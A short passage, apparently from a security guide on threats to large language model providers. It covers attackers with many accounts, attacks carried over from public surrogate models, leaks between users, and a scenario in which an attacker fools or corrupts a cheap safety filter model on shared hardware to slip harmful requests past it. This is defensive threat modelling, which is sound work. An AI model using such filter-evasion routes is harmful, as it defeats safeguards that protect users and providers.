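#### A large provider's interface

Customers of a large language model normally can't run their own programs on the machines that serve it, and a model that fills eight GPUs leaves little room for other programs. The provider should plan for attackers with many accounts and plenty of queries, because it sells queries. Attacks developed on public surrogate models already work well against such services, so the provider should include them in its first round of testing.

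A provider should spend money on preventing leaks between users before leaks of the model's architecture, because leaks between users harm customers who can't protect themselves, and several of the remedies are cheap. Databases and management networks come next, since an attacker who reaches them gets direct control without a side channel.

A single service may need more than one column of the table. A provider might run its main model on its own GPUs and, to save money, run a small filter model on rented processors shared with other customers. An attacker who fools or corrupts the filter can get harmful requests past it without attacking the main model.
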